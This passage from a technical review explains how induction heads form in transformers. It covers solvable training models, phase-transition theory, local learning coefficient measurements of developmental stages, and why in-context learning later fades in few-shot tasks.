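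The later part is fast because $s_1$ appears in an exponential nested inside another exponential. Once $s_2$ has reached 8, raising $s_1$ from 0 to 2 raises the first layer's attention to the right item from 11% to 48%, which in turn raises the second layer's attention to the correct label from 13% to 74%. The loss landscape slopes gently in the slow phase and then falls steeply.

The model also predicts what happens without the slow phase. If there are only eight possible labels, every context contains all of them, so the network cannot rule any out. All three slopes vanish at the origin, which becomes a saddle point. To leave it, $s_2$ and $s_3$ must grow with the same sign. The induction head forms if both become positive. If both become negative, the target attends least to the correct label and the classifier lowers the scores of the labels it retrieves, so the loss falls only slowly.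 When Reddy trained a simplified network with eight labels, only two of six runs learned to use the context properly. The full network also learned reliably only when there were more labels than the context contained.

Naming any label from the context therefore helps the induction head form, because it makes $s_3$ positive first. Edelman's team found that token counting instead delayed the better rule. The results are compatible if a simple strategy helps when it trains a part that the later circuit reuses and hinders when it pushes a part the wrong way. Reddy adds that the slow phase may be unnecessary in language models that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, since their output already matches the labels.

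### Three directions out of nineteen

Reddy chose the three numbers by hand, but Muşat and colleagues show that gradient descent can single them out. After training a standard two-layer attention-only transformer, they found that one simple pattern dominated each weight matrix. They then built a simplified version that replaces the separate key and query matrices in each layer with a single matrix, drops the value matrices, and appends each layer's output to the residual stream instead of adding it. This version has $28D^2$ weights, where $D$ is the dimension of the item, label and position vectors.

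The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that every update uses the exact average gradient over all possible data, and that rotations do not change the data distribution. For example, rotating all the item vectors together does not change their probability. The average gradient is then also unchanged by rotation, and the only matrices with this property are multiples of the identity or of one fixed matrix that links the positions of an item and its label. This leaves 3 free parameters in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output layer, so training stays in a 19-dimensional space however large $D$ is.

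In the experiments, only three of the 19 numbers grew large, and they correspond to Reddy's $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$. Training these three alone gave much the same loss curve, with a slightly earlier drop, so the other 16 do not help the induction head form.

To calculate the timing, the team kept only the three numbers and assumed orthogonal inputs and a query that always refers to the last pair. The network cannot use the answer's fixed position because the position vectors are random. With $N$ pairs in the context, the initial gradient of the output number is proportional to $1/N$, while the gradients of the two attention numbers are at most proportional to $1/N^2$. The output number therefore passes 1/2 first, after a time proportional to $N$. The second layer's number passes 1/2 next, followed by the first layer's, both after times proportional to $N^2$. Simulations with different values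 of $N$ match these predictions.

An attention score of 1/2 is a low threshold, because it makes the first layer's weight on the right item only $e^{1/2} \approx 1.65$ times its weight on any other token. The theorem is therefore better evidence for when the attention numbers start to matter than for when the head works well.

### Sequence length, dimension and repetition

Zucchet and colleagues simplify further, to a single attention layer. The input is a sequence of $T$ random vectors of dimension $d$, and the target is a fixed linear function of the last vector. The network has to learn both this function and to attend to the last position. Its attention scores are free parameters that do not depend on the input's content.

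Starting from zero weights and uniform attention, and again using the exact average loss, they reduce training to two numbers. One is the output weight $w$, which measures how far the network has learned the linear function. The other is $\Delta$, the lead of the last position's attention score over the others. While attention to the last position is still small, the equations are approximately

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{\sqrt{d}\,T}, \qquad \frac{d\Delta}{dt} = \frac{w\,e^{\Delta}}{\sqrt{d}\,T}$$

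At first $\Delta$ does not change, because the output weight $w$ is zero. This weight grows slowly because the relevant vector receives only $1/T$ of the attention. As $w$ grows, $\Delta$ starts to rise, which makes both grow faster.

Zucchet's team linearise the equations around the starting point. The loss falls by a share $\varepsilon$ after a time of about

$$t_\varepsilon = \frac{\sqrt{d}\,T}{2}\,\ln\left(2\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,T\right)$$

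Keeping the exponential gives a simpler estimate. Dividing one equation by the other gives $\Delta = w^2/2$, and $w$ then diverges at $t = \sqrt{\pi/2}\,\sqrt{d}\,T \approx 1.25\sqrt{d}\,T$. Nguyen and Reddy's formula for the race between copying and memorising has the same form because it comes from the same pair of equations. In the simulations, the plateau length follows $1.51\,T^{0.99}d^{0.49}$. For $T = 512$ and $d = 64$, this fit gives about 5,600 time units, and the simple estimate gives about 5,100.

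The model also shows why repetition shortens the plateau. If the relevant vector occurs $B$ times in the sequence, uniform attention gives it $B$ times as much weight, so $T/B$ replaces $T$ in the formula. Repetition across sequences works differently. If one particular vector fills the relevant position with probability $p$, the time to leave the plateau is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}\,T}{\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}}$$

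With $d = 64$ and $p = 0.5$, the plateau is about a quarter as long. The network quickly learns to handle the common vector, which pushes attention toward the right position and so speeds up learning for all other vectors. The benefit is temporary, because training on such uneven data is slower in the long run.

The exponents do not carry over to ordinary transformers. With two layers, four heads and the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight, the plateau's length scaled as $d^{1.29}T^{0.80}B^{-0.80}$. Plain gradient descent was up to almost 100 times slower than Adam on the hardest versions of the task. As predicted, longer sequences and larger dimensions still delayed the drop, and repetition made it happen earlier.

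They also held when a transformer had to recall a query's partner from a list of pairs. Repetition across sequences made this ability emerge up to twice as fast. With too much repetition, however, the network did badly on lists without repetition, possibly because it can name the most frequent value when the query's pair occurs several times.

Zucchet and colleagues suggest that a longer list delays this ability so strongly because the network has to learn two attention patterns that depend on each other. Both layers learned their patterns at about the same time, and the loss dropped only once. This is compatible with Muşat's order, in which the two attention numbers emerge one after the other but on the same timescale.

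### Saddle points and the length of the delay

Saddle points can delay training by very different amounts. If the loss curves downwards in some direction, the saddle is strict, and a small departure from it grows exponentially. At a degenerate saddle, this curvature may be zero, so the network leaves much more slowly.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculate this delay for feedforward networks, which have no attention. They start $r$ layers with weights of a small size $\varepsilon$ and the rest at normal size. If $\Gamma$ measures the average correlation between input and target, the time to leave the saddle is proportional to

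$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\; (r=1), \qquad \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\Gamma} \;\; (r=2), \qquad \frac{1}{\Gamma\,\varepsilon^{\,r-2}} \;\; (r \ge 3)$$

The total depth of the network changes only the constants. The product toy model behaves the same way, in that smaller starting values delay the drop far more for a product of three numbers than for a product of two.

Unlike these networks, the attention models have a small but non-zero gradient on the output weight even if every weight starts at zero, because uniform attention already passes on a weak trace of the right answer. The plateau is long because the context dilutes this trace, not because the weights start out tiny. The formulas of Muşat's and Zucchet's teams therefore contain the number of pairs or the sequence length, but not the starting size $\varepsilon$. Reddy's network with only eight labels is the exception, since the trace there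 does not help to choose among the labels and the network starts at an exact saddle.

### What counts as a phase transition

In physics, a phase transition is a change in the state of a system at a certain value of a control parameter, such as temperature. To describe it, physicists choose an order parameter $x$, which measures the property that changes, and a function $S(x)$ that is lowest at the most probable state. There are two main kinds of transition.

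In a second-order transition, the order parameter changes continuously, but its rate of change does not. An example is

$$S(x) = \frac{r}{2}x^2 + \frac{1}{4}x^4$$

where $r$ is the control parameter. For positive $r$ the minimum is at $x = 0$. For negative $r$ it is at $x = \pm\sqrt{-r}$, so it has moved only to ±0.1 when $r = -0.01$. The valley around zero becomes flat as $r$ approaches zero, which makes random fluctuations in $x$ larger and so gives a warning.

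In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps. An example is

$$S(x) = \frac{r}{2}x^2 - x^4 + \frac{1}{2}x^6$$

When $r = 1$, the function is equally low at $x = 0$ and $x = \pm 1$. As $r$ falls just below 1, the lowest point jumps from zero to near ±1, but zero is still a local minimum, so the system can remain there for a while even though a better state exists. Melting ice, which Olsson's team used as an analogy, is a first-order transition.

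A crossover is a fast but smooth change, with no jump or kink. Jumps and kinks occur only in the limit of an infinitely large system, so a steep curve from a single finite network cannot show which of the three has occurred.

### How much data the copying step needs

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) applies these definitions to the first half of the induction circuit. The network has one attention layer with one head, and at each position it must output the previous token. Each sequence contains $n = 25$ random tokens from a vocabulary of $V = 5$. The control parameter is $P$, the number of training sequences.

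The theory does not follow the weights through training. It begins with a prior, the probability of each attention pattern if the weights are random, and then calculates which pattern is most probable after the network has seen the training data. It assumes a very wide network, long sequences and strong regularisation, which penalises large weights. Let $A$ be the attention weight on the previous token and $A'$ the weight on any other single token. For ordinary softmax attention, the function to minimise has roughly the form

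$$S(A) \;\propto\; \frac{1}{g}\,\ln^2\frac{A}{A'} \;-\; \frac{P}{n}\,F(A)$$

The constant $g$ reflects the size of the weights under the prior. The first term is zero for uniform attention and penalizes departures from it. With 25 tokens, putting 90% of the attention on the previous token makes $A/A'$ equal to 216, so the penalty is about $29/g$. The function $F$ measures how much the pattern improves the fit to the data, and it also depends somewhat on $P$. The second term matters more as the amount of data grows, and copying is favored once $P$ exceeds a threshold that grows roughly as $n\ln^2 n$.

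At about 300 sequences, $S$ has two equally deep minima, one with weak copying and one with strong copying. The most probable pattern jumps from one to the other, a first-order transition. The team trained ten networks for each of 14 values of $P$, and the loss fell abruptly near 300 sequences, as the theory predicts.

Lavie and colleagues compare this with linear attention, which uses the attention scores without softmax. Softmax weights always sum to one, so even an untrained head averages over the context. Linear attention weights can all be zero, so the network has to learn to use the context at all. In the theory, it begins to attend evenly to all tokens at about 23 sequences, in a second-order transition, although the discussion of the experiments puts this at about 100. The even pattern then gradually turns into copying around 300 to 400 sequences, which is a crossover because the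 only true transition has already happened.

The team conclude that copying in softmax networks may emerge without any warning. This is too strong for a single training run, because each point on their curve is a separate network trained to the end on a different amount of data, so the jump is a difference between networks. In the models of Reddy, Muşat and Zucchet, the output weight grows measurably during the plateau, before the loss drops. The tested values of $P$ around the jump are also 25 to 100 sequences apart, so the experiments alone could not distinguish a true jump from a steep but smooth rise.

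### Training steps or training data

| Model | What increases along the curve | Numbers left | What forms first | What lengthens the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy | Training time | 3 | Output | No labels to rule out |
| Muşat and colleagues | Training time | 3 of 19 | Output | Number of pairs, squared |
| Zucchet and colleagues | Training time | 2 | Output | $\sqrt{d}\,T/B$ |
| Lavie and colleagues, softmax | Training sequences | 1 | Not modelled | About $n\ln^2 n$ |

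In Reddy's, Muşat's and Zucchet's models, the delay comes from the path that gradient descent takes. Their equations use an average loss, as if the data were unlimited, and still produce a plateau. In Lavie's theory, the delay comes from the amount of data and would remain even if a perfect optimiser found the best weights at once.

These explanations make different predictions about batch size. Doubling the batch size would not change the number of updates before formation if only the path mattered, and would halve it if only the amount of data mattered. The law that Aoyama's team fitted to language models lies between the two, with a 23% reduction for each doubling. This does not prove that both causes operate, because larger batches also make gradients less noisy, and noise can slow learning along the path.

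A more direct test would be to stop supplying new text partway through the plateau and continue training on text the model has already seen. If the induction head still formed after about the usual number of updates, the amount of data would not be the limit. Chen's team came close to this test when they masked most of the samples, and the head still formed. Their result favours the path as the explanation, although the remaining samples may have been enough data.

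### Which part forms first

In all three models of training time, the output learns first. In Reddy's and Muşat's models, the second layer's matching follows, and the first layer's attention to the previous token comes last. The order was similar in Bietti's experiments. The agreement among the models is less independent than it looks, because all three start with uniform attention, which favours the output.

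Lavie's theory cannot determine the order because it averages over all the weights and describes only the attention pattern. Lavie and colleagues still link their averaging and copying stages to the two timescales in Muşat's proof, but the first of those timescales reflects a change in the output weight, not in attention. Muşat's network also uses softmax attention, although Lavie and colleagues describe it as a linear transformer.

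The order in which the circuit's parts form in the solvable models applies when the circuit has to form from nothing. We should not expect the same order in every language model, since previous-token heads can be useful before induction heads exist.

### Assumptions that language models break

Zero initialisation makes the equations solvable, but language models start from small random weights. Singh's experiments with different random starts suggest that these weights can give some heads an early advantage, so a single formation time for all runs is an idealisation. Zucchet's team checked their two-number model with random starting weights and ordinary sampling noise, and it still matched the simulations well.

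Merging the key and query matrices removes one of the multiplications in the circuit. Rawal and DeWeese's result suggests that an extra small factor could lengthen the delay, though they did not study attention. Lavie's team calculate that the merged matrix gives the same prior over attention patterns as separate matrices when the network's width is much larger than the sequence length. Their network meets this condition, with a width of 10,000 and sequences of 25 tokens, but a language model with a width of 768 and a context of 1,024 tokens does not.

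The choice of targets matters most for Lavie and colleagues' result. Their network is trained to output the previous token at every position, so the copying step gets a direct signal from the start. A language model has no such target for this step, so the theory leaves out the dependence between layers, which is a main cause of the delay in the gradient models. Lavie and colleagues name a two-layer network as the next step and do not know whether its transition would still be first-order.

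One could test for a first-order transition by training one group of these networks from random weights and another from weights that already copy, using the same number of sequences for both, just below the threshold. In a first-order transition, both states can be stable there, so the second group could keep copying while the first never learned to. In a crossover, both groups should end in the same state. Measuring how much the attention scores vary between runs as the number of sequences approaches the threshold would help identify a second-order transition, in which this variation should grow before the scores themselves change.

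## Stages of training seen in the geometry of the loss

The solvable models predict the length of a plateau only after reducing the network to a few numbers. For language models with millions of weights, researchers at the University of Melbourne and Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation, have measured the shape of the loss around the model's weights at many checkpoints and used changes in that shape to divide training into stages. The method doesn't require knowing in advance which circuit will form.

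### Weight settings that do almost as well

Every setting of the weights has a loss, so one can picture the loss as a landscape in which training moves downhill. In the toy model with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$, the lowest points form a surface, because changes such as doubling $a$ and halving $b$ keep $abc$ at 1. A landscape is degenerate where the weights can change in this way without affecting the loss. Neural networks are highly degenerate, so the number of weights is a poor measure of their complexity. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, a statistical theory of such models.

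Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted the theory's measure of complexity to a single point in the landscape. Let $w^*$ be a setting with the lowest loss in its neighbourhood, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is less than $\epsilon$ higher. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\ln \epsilon)^{m-1}$$

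The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. The whole number $m$ equals 1 in the examples below, so the volume is proportional to $\epsilon^\lambda$. Halving a small error then requires specifying the weights with about $\lambda$ more bits. The higher the coefficient, the more details of the weights have to be right.

With a single weight $w$ and the minimum at zero, the volume is the width of the interval in which the loss stays below $\epsilon$:

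| Loss | Allowed values of $w$ for $\epsilon = 0.01$ | Allowed values for $\epsilon = 0.0001$ | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | ±0.1 | ±0.01 | 1/2 |
| $100w^2$ | ±0.01 | ±0.001 | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | ±0.32 | ±0.1 | 1/4 |
| 0 (the weight has no effect) | any | any | 0 |

The coefficient depends only on the rate at which the valley narrows, not on its curvature, so $100w^2$ has the same coefficient as $w^2$ even though its valley is much narrower. The contributions of weights that affect the loss independently add up, so $d$ weights with quadratic valleys give a coefficient of $d/2$. The toy model has three weights, but its loss depends only on their product, so its coefficient at $a=b=c=1$ is 1/2 instead of 3/2.

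### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure this volume directly in millions of dimensions, so Lau's team estimate the coefficient by disturbing the weights. Starting from $w^*$, a sampling program takes many small random steps. At each step, the gradient pulls the weights towards lower loss and a second force pulls them back towards $w^*$. In the long run, the program visits a setting $w$ with a probability proportional to

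$$\exp\left(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples, $\beta$ sets how much the loss counts and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pull back to $w^*$. The estimate is the average rise in loss, suitably scaled:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\bigl(\text{average of } \ell_n(w) - \ell_n(w^*)\bigr)$$

For the loss $w^2$ without the pull, the average rise is $1/(2n\beta)$, so the estimate is 1/2, the correct value. For $w^4$, the average rise is $1/(4n\beta)$ and the estimate is 1/4. Lau's team also found the estimates accurate in deep linear networks, for which theory gives the true coefficient.

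### Five stages in a small language model

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to a two-layer attention-only model with 3.4 million parameters and a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens. The model trained on about 5 billion tokens of The Pile over 50,000 steps. The team estimated the coefficient at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve and placed a stage boundary wherever it levelled off. The estimates took about 200 GPU hours, compared with about six for training the model.

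They then looked for changes in the model during each stage:

| Steps | Coefficient | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Rises | Which token usually follows which |
| 900–6,500 | Rises | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and the use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Falls | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | Rises | Induction heads, with a jump in the gain from context |
| 17,000–50,000 | Mostly level | No major change found |

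The induction heads formed between about 0.9 and 1.7 billion tokens, similar to the earlier date for the phase change in Olsson's small models. The progression from token pairs to longer sequences to induction also resembles the stages in Edelman's Markov-chain experiments, although here the first rules are stored in the weights.

The circuit's parts began to connect well before any head showed its final behaviour. Near the start of the second stage, the future induction heads began to read from the subspaces that first-layer heads write to. These connections later weakened, except those with the previous-token heads.

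The fall in the third stage is the least understood result. Hoogland's team suggest that interactions between heads may cause it, but they did not identify a mechanism. Their other experiment, on a small transformer that learned linear regression from examples in its context, offers a possible kind of explanation. Late in training, many weights in that model's normalisation layers, which rescale the residual stream, shrank to nearly zero. Weights that multiply the rescaled values then have little effect, which lowers the coefficient. The team do not show that this happens in the language model.

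The coefficient can also fall when no induction circuit forms. A one-layer language model, which cannot build the circuit, showed a similar fall between steps 400 and 900, followed by a noticeable bump in its loss. The team did not investigate the cause closely.

### A coefficient for each head

A coefficient for the whole model cannot show which head is changing. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), Wang, Hoogland and colleagues therefore perturbed the weights of one head at a time, keeping all other weights fixed. They also measured the loss on particular kinds of text, such as computer code, to see which kinds each head's weights mattered for.

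In the same two-layer model, the heads' curves were similar at first and then diverged. An automatic clustering of the curves agreed with a classification of the heads by behaviour. Among the second-layer heads, those that had memorised many common phrases ended with high coefficients, while the two induction heads ended with low ones. This fits the idea that the coefficient measures complexity, since a general copying rule takes less information to specify than a long list of phrases.

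Wang's team label the two induction heads 1:6 and 1:7 (layer, then head, counting from zero). The heads had almost the same coefficient on general text, but 1:6 had a clearly higher one on code. The team therefore predicted that 1:6 had specialised in code. Examples supported the prediction, since removing 1:6 harmed the model most on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

The curves on code also suggested that head 1:7 formed several thousand steps before head 1:6. To check this, the team disabled each induction head in turn and measured the gain from context with the other still active. With 1:7 disabled, the gain appeared at about the time the coefficient of 1:6 peaked, and with 1:6 disabled, it appeared at about the time the coefficient of 1:7 peaked. The fourth stage in Hoogland's table therefore contains at least two events. This is direct evidence that a single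 jump in the in-context learning score can hide heads forming at different times.

Wang's team also found that, around step 8,500, the heads that would become the circuit's previous-token and induction heads were still helping to predict common token sequences. This supports one of the answers that Nanda's team gave to the composition argument, that a head may first become useful for another purpose and later join the circuit. It also suggests why a head's coefficient might fall. From about the third stage onwards, the heads' information about patterns that a one-layer model can predict declined relative to their information about text in general. Some heads may therefore have been losing simple memorised sequences, though this has not been shown to cause the fall in the whole model's coefficient.

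### Susceptibilities and influence

Later work by the same programme measures a head's susceptibility, which is how it responds when the data change slightly. *Structural Inference* (2025) calculated susceptibilities for individual tokens in the same two-layer model and used principal component analysis to find the main patterns. The strongest pattern was common to most heads and distinguished word endings from word beginnings. The second separated the induction circuit from the remaining heads, which responded to repeated sequences in the opposite way.

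This grouping included the two induction heads, the two previous-token heads and a fifth head that attends almost entirely to the current token. The standard account of the circuit does not include this fifth head, and Wang's team do not fully understand what it does. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found the same circuit in the model's susceptibilities and in a map that places tokens with similar susceptibilities close together. The main new finding about induction heads is that researchers can recover the circuit from its response to data without first testing heads on repeated random tokens, though they still used the earlier head scores to recognise what they had found.

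Lee and colleagues used a related sampling method to track how strongly training on one token affects the loss on another. They trained a new 14-million-parameter model and saved it more often, because the public Pythia checkpoints were too far apart to follow the formation of induction heads. The influence between tokens in repeated sequences rose sharply, peaked and then stabilised. The induction scores of the relevant heads began to rise just before influence did, so measuring influence did not reveal the change in the heads any earlier.

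### Estimator settings and small models

The definition of the coefficient assumes that the weights are at a local minimum, but during training they usually are not. A sampler that starts elsewhere can move downhill and even produce a negative estimate. Hoogland's team report that the estimates were stable when the pull back to the starting weights was strong enough, but acknowledge that theory doesn't yet explain why they work away from a minimum. Wang's team also do not trust the absolute values in transformers, and expect only the order to be right, such as which of two heads has the higher coefficient.

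The answer also depends on the size of the neighbourhood, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out. Suppose the loss is $w_1^2 w_2^4$ and the weights are at $(0,1)$. In a small neighbourhood, only $w_1$ has to stay near zero to keep the loss low, so the coefficient is 1/2. A neighbourhood with a radius above 1 also contains points where $w_2 = 0$, and the coefficient drops to 1/4. In practice, the strength of the pull sets the neighbourhood's size. Hoogland's team recommend making the pull as weak as possible without letting the sampler escape to better solutions.

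The choice of $n\beta$, the amount of smoothing and the spacing of the checkpoints can all move the stage boundaries. When Wang's team increased $n\beta$ from 23 to 30 and tested the model on other datasets, the fall in the third stage moved from steps 6,500–8,500 to 5,500–8,000 on some datasets and flattened on many others. They think the new setting is a more likely cause than the datasets. The start of the fall moved by 1,000 steps, half the length of the stage, so the stage boundaries don't precisely date when previous-token heads form. Hoogland and colleagues reply that the procedure needs no further human judgement once these choices are fixed, and they found the first four stages in all five training runs with different random seeds.

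Curvature measurements give some independent support for these stages. Wang's team used a different method to estimate the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvature in all directions. The estimates showed the boundary at step 900 and the one between the third and fourth stages, but not the one between the second and third. The evidence is therefore stronger for the boundary just before the induction heads form than for the one where the fall begins.

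The evidence about language models is still narrow, because Hoogland, Wang and the two studies of susceptibilities all examined the same small two-layer design. Induction heads may also form at an unusual time in this design. For its batch and context size, Aoyama's formula predicts that they begin to form at about step 1,400, but their scores rose only after step 8,500. Hoogland's team present their results as case studies, not universal stages, and expect changes in larger models to be more gradual. They also expect only large changes to appear in the coefficient of a whole model. Measuring heads separately could help detect smaller changes, but would require many more estimates.

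### Whether the coefficient explains the timing

The explanatory claim rests on Bayesian statistics. Given $n$ training examples, the most probable group of similar solutions is the one with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

$$F \approx n\ell + \lambda \ln n$$

Suppose a model without an induction circuit has a loss $\ell$ of 3.10 and a coefficient $\lambda$ of 50, while one with the circuit has a loss of 3.00 and a coefficient of 140. The simpler model, without the circuit, has lower free energy up to about 8,100 examples, and the model with the circuit has lower free energy after that. The most probable solution changes abruptly at that point, although nothing unusual happens in the data. If the circuit reduced the loss by only half as much, the switch would come at about 17,600 examples.

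The Bayesian account suggests that induction heads should form sooner when the text is more repetitive, because repetition makes the circuit more useful. Chen and colleagues found that they do, but models of gradient descent also predict this, so the result doesn't favour the Bayesian account.

The account also has difficulty explaining the third stage, in which the coefficient falls. A lower coefficient at the same loss reduces the free energy, but Hoogland's team point out that an ideal Bayesian learner would not be expected to settle on the more complex of two equally good solutions in the first place. They attribute the discrepancy to some difference between Bayesian inference and training by gradient descent, and they call a full theory of these falls an open problem.

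There is no evidence yet that the coefficient determines when induction heads form. Hoogland's team located the boundaries after training and then checked what had changed. They did not alter the coefficient to see whether the heads would form earlier or later. Their paper has appeared under two titles, one with the claim that degeneracy "drives" development and one with "and" in place of "drives". The second is more accurate, since the team say that establishing a causal link is beyond the scope of the paper. For now, the coefficient is best seen as a marker of change. Unlike the prefix-matching score, it can reveal that something formed without anyone specifying what to look for, but other measurements are needed to identify what formed.

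A stronger test would be to predict when induction heads form. Researchers could estimate the loss and coefficient of two versions of a small network, one with a complete induction circuit and one prevented from forming it, and calculate where their free energies cross. They could then vary the repetition in the training data and see whether the heads form earlier or later by the predicted amount. If the predictions failed while the coefficient still changed whenever the heads formed, the coefficient would be a useful marker of their formation but would not explain its timing.

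## How in-context learning fades in few-shot tasks

Most experiments on the formation of induction circuits end soon after the circuit starts working, but longer runs show that a model's in-context strategy can later fade even as the loss keeps falling. This fading is called transience, and researchers have studied it mainly in the few-shot task designed by Chan's team, in which a model can either copy a label from the context or recall it from its weights.

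### Rise, peak and decline

Chan's team stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of model for up to 50 million steps. Their standard model had 12 layers and learned 1,600 classes of handwritten characters, with 20 images of each. Every training sequence was bursty, so the model could solve each one by copying the label next to an image of the query's class. Accuracy on the in-context test rose, peaked after more than 500,000 steps, and then fell until the ability was gone. Meanwhile, accuracy on the in-weights test slowly increased and the training loss kept falling.

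Chan's team had already seen in-context learning fade when some training sequences were not bursty. Copying cannot solve those sequences, so the model eventually has to memorise. The fading in the longer runs is more surprising because copying was enough for every sequence.

The models could memorise each image's label because the 32,000 individual images recurred constantly, always with the same labels. They were not overfitting to repeated sequences, since the images and labels can form about $10^{27}$ different sequences and the longest runs used at most 1.6 billion.

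The team then varied the data and the model:

| Change | Peak of in-context accuracy | Decline after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| More classes | Higher | Slower |
| 20 images per class instead of 10 | Higher | Faster |
| 160 images per class instead of 20 | Lower | Faster |
| Moderately skewed class frequencies (Zipf exponent 1) | Much later | Slow |
| Strongly skewed class frequencies (exponent 2) | None | – |
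| More layers | No consistent effect | About the same |
| Wider embeddings | Higher | Slower |

Several of these changes postponed the decline, but none prevented it. It also occurred when the team replaced the images with token embeddings from Meta's LLaMA language models, grouped into 3,200 classes of five similar tokens. In all eight datasets of this kind, in-context learning faded whenever it appeared, and sooner than with images. One random start produced no in-context learning. The task was still to match items with labels, so this experiment is only slightly closer to training on ordinary text.

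### The strategy that takes over

The in-weights test suggested that the models were replacing copying with recall, yet their accuracy on that test stayed low. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found out why in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* by reproducing the effect in a much smaller network. The network had two attention-only layers with eight heads each and learned 12,800 classes. Each sequence contained two labelled images, one from the query's class, followed by the query.

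Suppose that character X always had label 24 in training and character Y always had label 25. Four test sets separate the possible strategies:

| Test | Context | Query | Correct answer | What success requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | X 0, Y 1 | X | 0 | Copying the label next to the matching image |
| In-weights | Two other characters with their usual labels | X | 24 | Recall without any help from the context |
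| Hybrid | Two other characters, one of them labelled 24 | X | 24 | Recall, with the right label in view |
| Flip | X 25, Y 24 | X | 25 | Preferring the context to the stored pairing |

On every test except the in-weights one, the team compared only the model's outputs for the two labels in the context, so chance is 50%. On the flip test, a model that always copies scores 100% and one that always follows the trained pairing scores 0%.

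Copying appeared first and dominated early. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network could use both strategies, and the flip score gradually dropped to zero. By the end, the network scored 98.7% on the hybrid test. On the in-weights test, it scored only 0.08% after a run 16 times as long, where chance is about 0.008%. The final strategy therefore needs the right label to be in the context, but takes the pairing of image and label from the weights. The team calls this strategy context-constrained in-weights learning. The 2023 study had found an early sign of it, as its models also did better when the right label appeared somewhere in the context.

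The second layer carries out this strategy with skip-trigrams of the form "label … query, so label". Its heads attend from the query to the label it had in training, regardless of which image is now next to that label, and copy the label to the output. The flip test therefore distinguishes a stored skip-trigram from an induction head, as the swapped labels do in the prompt about apples and carrots. To check that the heads copy labels, the team set how much attention a single head gave to each of the two labels, and the network's output followed the attention almost perfectly.

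The eight heads behave alike on average but differ on individual sequences. Sharpening one head's attention improved its accuracy when it worked alone, but often made the whole network worse. The team suspects that the heads share the storage of the 12,800 pairings, with overlap, but describes the evidence as preliminary. In their earlier network with 50 classes, by contrast, the induction heads' contributions added up.

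### The second layer stays, the first layer changes

While the network copies labels from the context, first-layer heads act as previous-token heads, attending from each label to the image before it. Later, these heads attend from each label to itself. The label's position then holds information only about the label, and the second layer matches the query against this information. The team think that the first layer learns to turn each label into something like a typical image of its class, but they could not verify this directly.

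They located the change by combining weights from different checkpoints of one run. When they put the final second layer and output weights into every earlier checkpoint, the network behaved almost exactly as the original had at that point in training, except during the initial flat period. The final second layer could therefore still copy from the context when paired with a first layer from the peak. They also froze the embedding and first layer at a chosen checkpoint and took the second layer from later ones, and the network's behaviour hardly changed after that checkpoint. These results show that the switch from copying to stored pairings takes place in the first layer.

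The fading of a strategy is therefore different from the loss of the heads that carried it out. Singh's team say that the induction heads remain, which is true of their weights. By the behavioural definition, however, they have stopped being induction heads, because on flipped sequences they no longer attend to the label that follows the matching image. A head's prefix-matching score could likewise fall without any change in the head itself if an earlier layer begins to supply it with different information. Comparing scores across checkpoints can reveal such a change, but locating it requires swapping or freezing layers.

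### Why copying appears at all

A network can learn the hybrid strategy without first learning to copy. When first-layer heads could not attend to the previous token, copying never appeared, but the hybrid strategy formed on about the same schedule. A one-layer network, which cannot form an induction circuit, also learned the hybrid strategy.

Copying seems to emerge more easily on data that also allows the network to memorise, because the two strategies can build the second layer together. When labels were assigned at random in each sequence, copying was the only strategy that worked, and the network got stuck on a long plateau. Given the finished second layer from the ordinary run, it learned to copy quickly.

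That second layer came from a network that had once copied, so copying might have shaped it. To rule this out, the team trained another network only on hybrid sequences, which copying cannot solve, and reused its second layer from different stages of training. Weights taken between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences let a new network learn to copy. Earlier and later weights did not, probably because the second layer was too unformed at first and too specialised later.

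Copying emerged and later faded when the team switched this second network to ordinary bursty sequences early in training, but it never emerged when they made the switch after the hybrid strategy had fully formed. This agrees with Nguyen and Reddy's model, in which copying fails to form if memorising finishes first.

The team also tested whether copying appears only because the random starting weights happen to contain most of the circuit. They retrained the network from the same starting weights with the three first-layer heads that had supported copying switched off. Copying still appeared, though slightly later, and faded somewhat more slowly, so it does not depend on those particular heads.

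### A loss function with two strategies

Singh's team condensed this account into a toy model, an extension of the one in which three vectors have to match a target product. It has four vectors. Vectors $b$ and $c$ stand for the second-layer parts that both strategies use, $a$ for the first-layer attention that copying needs and $d$ for the first-layer attention that the hybrid strategy needs. With stars for the target values, the loss is

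$$L = \bigl(\lVert a^* b^* c^* - a\,b\,c\rVert^2 + \mu\bigr)\,\lVert d^* b^* c^* - d\,b\,c\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert a\,d\rVert^2$$

The two errors multiply, so learning either strategy reduces the loss. The small constant $\mu$ leaves some loss even if the network copies perfectly. The last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$, because the first layer can attend in only one of two ways.

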